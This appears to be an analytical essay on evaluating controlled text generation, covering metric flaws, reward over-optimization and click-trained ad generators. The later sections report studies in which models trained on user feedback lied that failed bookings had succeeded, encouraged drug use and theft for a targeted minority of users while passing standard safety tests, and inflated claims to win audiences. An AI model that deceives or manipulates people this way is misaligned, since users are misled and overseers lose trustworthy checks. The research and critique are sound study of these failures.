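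The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) results add to the doubts. On the *Times* data, the baseline CVAE has almost the same ROUGE scores for comments and upvotes, but its BLEURT is −1.41 for comments and −0.89 for upvotes. This gap is larger than any difference between two GPT-2 versions, even though the articles for comments and upvotes come from the same collection. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which a change of BLEURT version between the two runs could have produced.

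On Webhose replies, adding causal features to the CVAE cut its ROUGE-1 from 0.124 to 0.031, while its BLEURT rose slightly. The metric-guided CVAE had the best BLEURT in the comparison, −0.69 on participation, although Goyal and colleagues consider the transformers clearly more fluent.

The CaM-Gen paper calls the references "a poor fit" because many different articles could answer the same prompt, and it recommends perplexity as the better guide. This criticism of ROUGE and BLEURT is fair here, but it leaves little support for the paper's claim that the system improves control while maintaining language quality. Without the reference scores, the claim depends on perplexity, which also falls when text becomes repetitive. It is therefore still unclear whether control reduces quality in CaM-Gen.

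Two baselines would have made the reference scores more useful. Scoring one real article against another with the same keywords and target would have shown what a perfect generator would get, and scoring generated articles against randomly chosen references would have given a lower limit. If both baselines were about −0.8, BLEURT would not distinguish good articles from irrelevant ones.

### Rewriting rewards copying

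When a system rewrites an existing text, the output is usually compared with the source using self-BLEU, which is BLEU with the original sentence as the reference. (A diversity score of the same name compares generated texts with one another.) The source-based score is a reasonable measure of how much wording survives, but a system can get a perfect score by changing nothing.

Hu and Li encountered this problem when they used their causal model to reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They trained and compared the systems on their skewed dataset, in which sentiment and business type are correlated.

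| System | Requested sentiment (%) | Self-BLEU against source |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2017 | 44.1 | 77.7 |
| He and colleagues, 2020 | 35.3 | 80.1 |
| Hu and Li, without balancing | 75.0 | 36.3 |
| Hu and Li, full model | 77.0 | 42.3 |

The two older systems preserve the most text because they often return the sentence unchanged. If systems were ranked on preservation alone, the one that reversed the sentiment least often would rank first.

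Mireshghallah and colleagues show the problem by including the unchanged source in their results. Their task was to rewrite story sentences so that characters act instead of wishing or needing. The unedited sentences have a BLEU of 100 and a BERTScore of 1.00, but 9.8% of them meet the target. The version of their system that met the target most often, at 89.4%, had a BLEU of 39.8.

Its BERTScore was still 0.93, and every other system scored between 0.94 and 0.96. One of their sample rewrites turns "mary needed new shoes" into "mary got new shoes". Most of the words are the same, but the meaning is different, and in a news report the change would be a factual error.

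A system that makes few edits can even score higher on faithfulness than human rewriters. In a test on making sentences more or less formal, human rewriters changed 7.7 words on average, and their versions had a BERTScore of 0.92 against the source. One version of Mireshghallah and colleagues' system changed 2.5 words and scored 0.93. That version also used BERTScore to choose its edits, so its score partly measured how well it had optimized the metric.

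Scoring outputs against a human rewrite instead of the source still rewards copying, though less, because people also keep some of the original wording. On sentiment, the same system had a BLEU of 19.7 against handwritten rewrites when it changed 1.8 words per sentence, and 15.8 when it changed 2.8. It reached the requested sentiment 82.9% of the time at the first setting and 90.0% at the second. Preservation scores are therefore useful only alongside control accuracy, with the unchanged source included for comparison.

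### Entailment checks and language-model judges

Entailment classifiers address meaning more directly. They estimate whether a source implies a sentence, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. If the source were "the council voted to close the library", a good classifier would label "the council voted not to close the library" a contradiction, even though only one word was added. The BLEURT experiments indirectly support this approach, since pre-training on entailment labels improved BLEURT's agreement with human raters, while pre-training on BLEU and ROUGE scores reduced it.

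Language models can now make the same kind of judgment from a written instruction. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, for example, supplements BLEU and BLEURT with a ChatGPT model that checks whether a generated conclusion contradicts its premises.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) measured how reliably language models judge the faithfulness of summaries. An annotator labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful to the source document, unfaithful or unclear, without seeing the models' answers. The best model, Qwen3-32B, differed from the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, differed on up to 29%.

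The summaries had about five sentences each, so these errors add up. If errors are independent, a judge that is wrong on 10% of sentences gets all five right 59% of the time, and one that is wrong on 29% does so 18% of the time.

Newer models may do better, but cost limits their use. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared faithfulness judgments from Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview with the researchers' own labels. The researchers tuned the judge's instructions on 540 examples and held back another 108 as a check. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both sets but was too expensive for the full study, so they used Kimi K3. Some examples had factually incorrect input data, which matters because a faithfulness judge must accept a statement that matches a false source.

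The choice of judge also affects the result. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found that language models can assess faithfulness where older scores can't. But one judge's answers varied between runs, and answers varied more between judges. Most of the judged scores fell below the usual thresholds for reliability, so the study recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers. It also suggests averaging scores from several judges, at extra cost.

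None of these checks would work on CaM-Gen's articles as they stand. A real article about one school closure neither implies nor contradicts a generated article about another, so an entailment classifier would label nearly every sentence neutral. A judge could check whether an article covers its topic and keywords, but would have no source to check the facts against. A publisher who gave the generator a draft or a reporter's notes could check every sentence against them.

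References can still help in evaluating open-ended writing if a judge model uses them as examples of quality. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models write, tested whether a judge model would order pairs of texts the same way as people's ratings from 1 to 5. It reports that a high-quality reference was the most important part of the judge's instructions, improving agreement by 36% on one of the four tasks. Unlike ROUGE, a judge can give a high rating to an article that shares few words with the reference.

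## Predicted outcomes and what readers actually do

Goyal and colleagues designed CaM-Gen to write articles that draw comments and replies, but they do not report testing the articles on readers. The classifier learned to predict engagement from past articles, and its predictions may not hold for the new ones.

Training against the classifier makes this less likely because it moves the generator toward any wording that raises the fastText score, which the journalists who wrote the past articles weren't trying to do. That wording can include combinations that no journalist used and that the classifier has learned nothing about.

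### Over-optimization

If this training goes on long enough, the predicted score keeps rising while the true outcome peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is expensive to measure when the true outcome is a human judgment, because someone has to collect new judgments at many points during training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgments by using a model with 6 billion parameters instead and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer it would score higher. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

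One way of optimizing was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the output had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The true score followed these curves:

best-of-n: true score = d · (a − b · d)

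reinforcement learning: true score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here, a determines how fast the true score rises at first, and b determines how strongly the small model's errors pull it down. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the true score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, where the program picks the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, where it picks from about 24 million, the true score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance.

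Random error alone can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus a random error, and that the true score and the error follow bell curves of the same width. Texts chosen for a predicted score 10 points above average will then have true scores that are, on average, 5 points above average, so the true score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

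Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the truth. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

How far one can safely optimize depends on the data behind the predictor. In a mathematical model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

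√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It implies that moving further from the starting model stops helping once K passes about log M. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Going from 1 million comparisons to 10 million raises it by about 8%.

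### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = predicted score − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The model that maximizes this objective gives each text a probability proportional to

p₀(text) · exp(predicted score / β)

where p₀ is the text's probability under the starting model. Suppose a generator can write only three articles. The starting model produces a dry report with a probability of 0.60, a lively one with 0.39 and a string of slogans with 0.01. A classifier puts their chances of drawing many comments at 0.2, 0.6 and 1. It is right about the two reports, but readers ignore the slogans.

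| β | KL divergence | Share of slogans | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 1% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 14% | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 58% | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 4.49 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A large β preserves the text but gives little control. A small β gives nearly perfect control according to the classifier, but turns nearly every article into a string of slogans. Of the settings in the table, 0.2 is best for readers, but the predicted score doesn't show this because it keeps improving as β decreases.

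The penalty also doesn't make the predictor more accurate. In the reinforcement-learning runs by Gao and colleagues, it raised the predicted score at a given divergence but not the true score. It affected the true score much as stopping training earlier would, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

CaM-Gen has no KL penalty, but its language-modeling loss, L_G, also constrains the generator, though less tightly, by keeping it close to real articles. If half of the generator's articles turned into slogans, the probability of every real article would roughly halve, which would add 0.69 to L_G. If the classifier gave the slogans a probability of nearly 1, compared with 0.2 for the articles they replaced, the metric loss would fall by 0.80, so the sum of the two losses would fall. A KL penalty would also depend on how improbable the slogans were under the starting model, which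 does not affect L_G.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

Advertising companies can test their generators on real readers, and Microsoft did so early on its search engine, Bing. In *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on the output of a click predictor. They added the generated ads to the existing pool, from which another click model selected the one to show. Over 8.8 days, with more than 3.5 million impressions for each version, clicks rose by 1.31% and revenue by 1.68%.

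In 2024, Meta ran a much larger test on Facebook using AdLlama, the ad-writing model that Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks. Its reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of ads, but on new pairs it picked the text with the higher click rate just 57% of the time.

Part of that weakness comes from noise in the click rates. The researchers required at least 2,000 impressions per text, which at a click rate of 3% yields about 60 clicks, give or take 8. With 2,000 impressions each, a text with a true rate of 3.3% would finish behind one with a true rate of 3.1% in about 36% of comparisons, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about 64% of the time on such pairs.

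AdLlama's training over-optimized the reward despite KL and length penalties. After a certain number of steps, the text became irrelevant or repetitive even though the reward kept rising. To decide which version to keep, the researchers tracked the score from a second reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of texts.

The test ran for ten weeks, from February 16 to April 25, and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States and about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model built on the same Llama 2 base but trained only to imitate curated ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with about 3.1%.

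Random assignment makes this good evidence that access to AdLlama caused more clicks. A predictor trained on past ads remained useful for new text, at least at the point where the researchers stopped training. The size of the effect is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as advertisers' earlier click rates, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The unadjusted click rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gap of 13%. Every group in the test had an AI tool, so the test shows what training on clicks added to an AI writer but not how AdLlama compares with people.

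Advertisers could select up to five versions of each ad to publish, and could edit the suggestions or ignore them. The click rate covers all the ads they created to prompt some action, including any without AI text, so it measures the effect of offering the tool rather than of a particular text. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average and the others created 16.8, though both groups created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions more.

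The extra variations may also explain part of the gain in clicks. Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best, so giving it more versions can raise clicks even if the average text is no better. If quality is normally distributed, the best of five versions is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four. The test can't separate this effect from better writing.

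The study also doesn't report purchases, whether the ads' claims were true, or whether people who clicked felt misled. It doesn't show what would happen if every advertiser had AdLlama. Ads compete for the same people's attention, so some of the extra clicks may have come at the expense of other ads.

### What else changes in the text

A text can win an audience by being less truthful. El and Zou (2025) tested for this in *Moloch's Bargain* by having two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

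GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who read two versions of each text, commented on them and chose one. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the winning versions. In a variant called "text feedback", the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' output for several problems.

These are some results for text feedback. The gain is how far a trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

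| Task and model | Gain | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Numbers not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Numbers not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
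| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Numbers not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Most of the problems became more common, but some of the increases are tiny. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and Llama misrepresented only about three more products. Qwen's increase on social media is more serious, at about 32 more posts. Success and harm are also less closely linked than the title suggests. Qwen misrepresented more products although its pitches hardly became more popular, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers.

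The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, and combining them makes the link look clearer than it is. The Llama version with the 6.3% sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% figure comes from the text-feedback version.

The "disinformation" check covered only numbers missing from the source, so a false claim without a number would have passed. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, where the article gave it as at least 78.

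The harms also depended on the audience. The original characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, but El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, sex and income. On average, misrepresentation still increased by 18% and populist language by 19%. But invented numbers in campaign statements stayed about the same on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell by 6%.

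El and Zou also didn't train a version on randomly chosen texts, which would have shown whether the harms came from pleasing an audience or from fine-tuning in general.

They checked one of the gains with real people. In 925 choices between sales pitches by 38 participants, the trained Llama won 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence because it treats all the choices as independent, though each person made about 24. The participants also only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Real customers who received a product unlike its description might leave bad reviews, which would make deception less rewarding.

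Harm can be harder to detect if a model has information about its reader. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when it admitted the failure, and after training it told them the booking had succeeded. In another, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because these users rated encouragement highly.

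Williams and colleagues then changed this second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Similar harms appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

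The obvious objection is that the researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and nobody knows what share would respond this way. They argue that a small share is enough, and the 2% result supports this. CaM-Gen couldn't single out such readers because it receives no information about them, but a system that tailors articles or ads to individuals could.

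### Newer data and more predictors

One remedy for over-optimization is to refresh the predictor. A publisher could release some generated articles, count the comments and retrain the classifier on the results. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. If the same total distance d is split into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score rises by

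b · d · log k

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, a single round is already past its peak and gives 1.23. Four rounds would give 4.00. This is a prediction, as the experiment was not run. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add together.

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in one round on human-written ads, and suggest adding the results of generated ads next. Updating a predictor with new results corrects its mistakes about readers, but doesn't help if readers reward something harmful. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings from their simulated users in every round, and the chatbot still learned to deceive them because they preferred the false answer.

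Combining several predictors can also limit the effect of any one predictor's errors. Suppose three classifiers give one article scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and another article 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55. The first has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.58, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.55 against 0.3. Training on the minimum avoids rewarding texts that score well only because one or two classifiers are wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such cautious scoring and combinations of reward models reduced over-optimization. The method is weaker when the classifiers share errors. Meta's second reward model was useful partly because it was trained on different data, though that data also came only from past ads.

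### Rules for truthfulness

The Bing system provides the clearest evidence that explicit rules can help. Wang and colleagues listed words that attract clicks but are often false, such as "free ship", "lowest price" and "official". Training penalized the generator for using them without support. For the most sensitive terms, the support had to come from the advertiser's own page. These are the results for ads written without knowing the user's search:

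| Generator | Predicted click rate | Ads that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate human-written ads | 0.290 | 7.42% |
| Trained on predicted clicks, no rules | 0.357 | 84.00% |
| Trained on predicted clicks, with rules | 0.312 | 0.49% |

Without the rules, almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free". The rules removed nearly all of these violations, along with about two-thirds of the predicted gain in clicks. Much of that gain therefore depended on claims the rules were meant to prevent.

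The 0.49% partly reflects the generator having learned the list, because it was trained and tested on the same rules. Human judges, who provide a better check, found the information accurate in 94.8% of the final system's ads, compared with 93.4% for the imitation model, so about one ad in twenty still had an error.

A list also can't cover every false claim. In one of the paper's examples, a user searched for veterinary practice loans from Bank of America. The generated ad offered "Bank of America Veterinary Loans" but led to the website of another company, 1st Med Financial. Wang and colleagues present the ad as an example of relevance to the search.

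A language model can look for a wider range of problems. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm but didn't end it. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped saying that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they should travel given the weather. Mixing in standard safety examples was less effective, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on safety tests but left much of the harmful behavior in place.

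### Restricting control to surface features

In their ethics statement, Goyal and colleagues argue that CaM-Gen doesn't make fake news worse because it optimizes syntax and surface features, such as word counts, rather than topic or meaning. They add that guiding a model toward these features may keep it from making less desirable changes to the content.

Besides the causal loss, CaM-Gen trains on the metric loss, whose classifier takes every word of the article as input. If "outbreak" or "scandal" predicts many comments, the metric loss rewards the generator for using the word, whether or not such an event happened. The researchers didn't test a version with the causal loss alone.

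Changing surface features can also change meaning. Cutting "Officials deny that" from "Officials deny that the vaccine caused the deaths" turns a denial into an assertion, and reduces the sentence from eight words to five and from three nouns to two. CaM-Gen's estimates link fewer words and fewer nouns to higher participation, so the cut moves both counts in the rewarded direction, and nothing in the causal loss would discourage it.

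Someone who wants to spread a false story can also supply it through the topic and keywords. Better control of the text's surface features would then help that story reach more people, even if the system did not change its content.

A stricter version of the idea could work for rewriting finished articles. It would drop the metric loss and reject any rewrite that added, removed or changed a factual claim. CaM-Gen would need a different design because it has no source text. The benefit might be small, since simple features of wording mattered little in the Upworthy headline tests.
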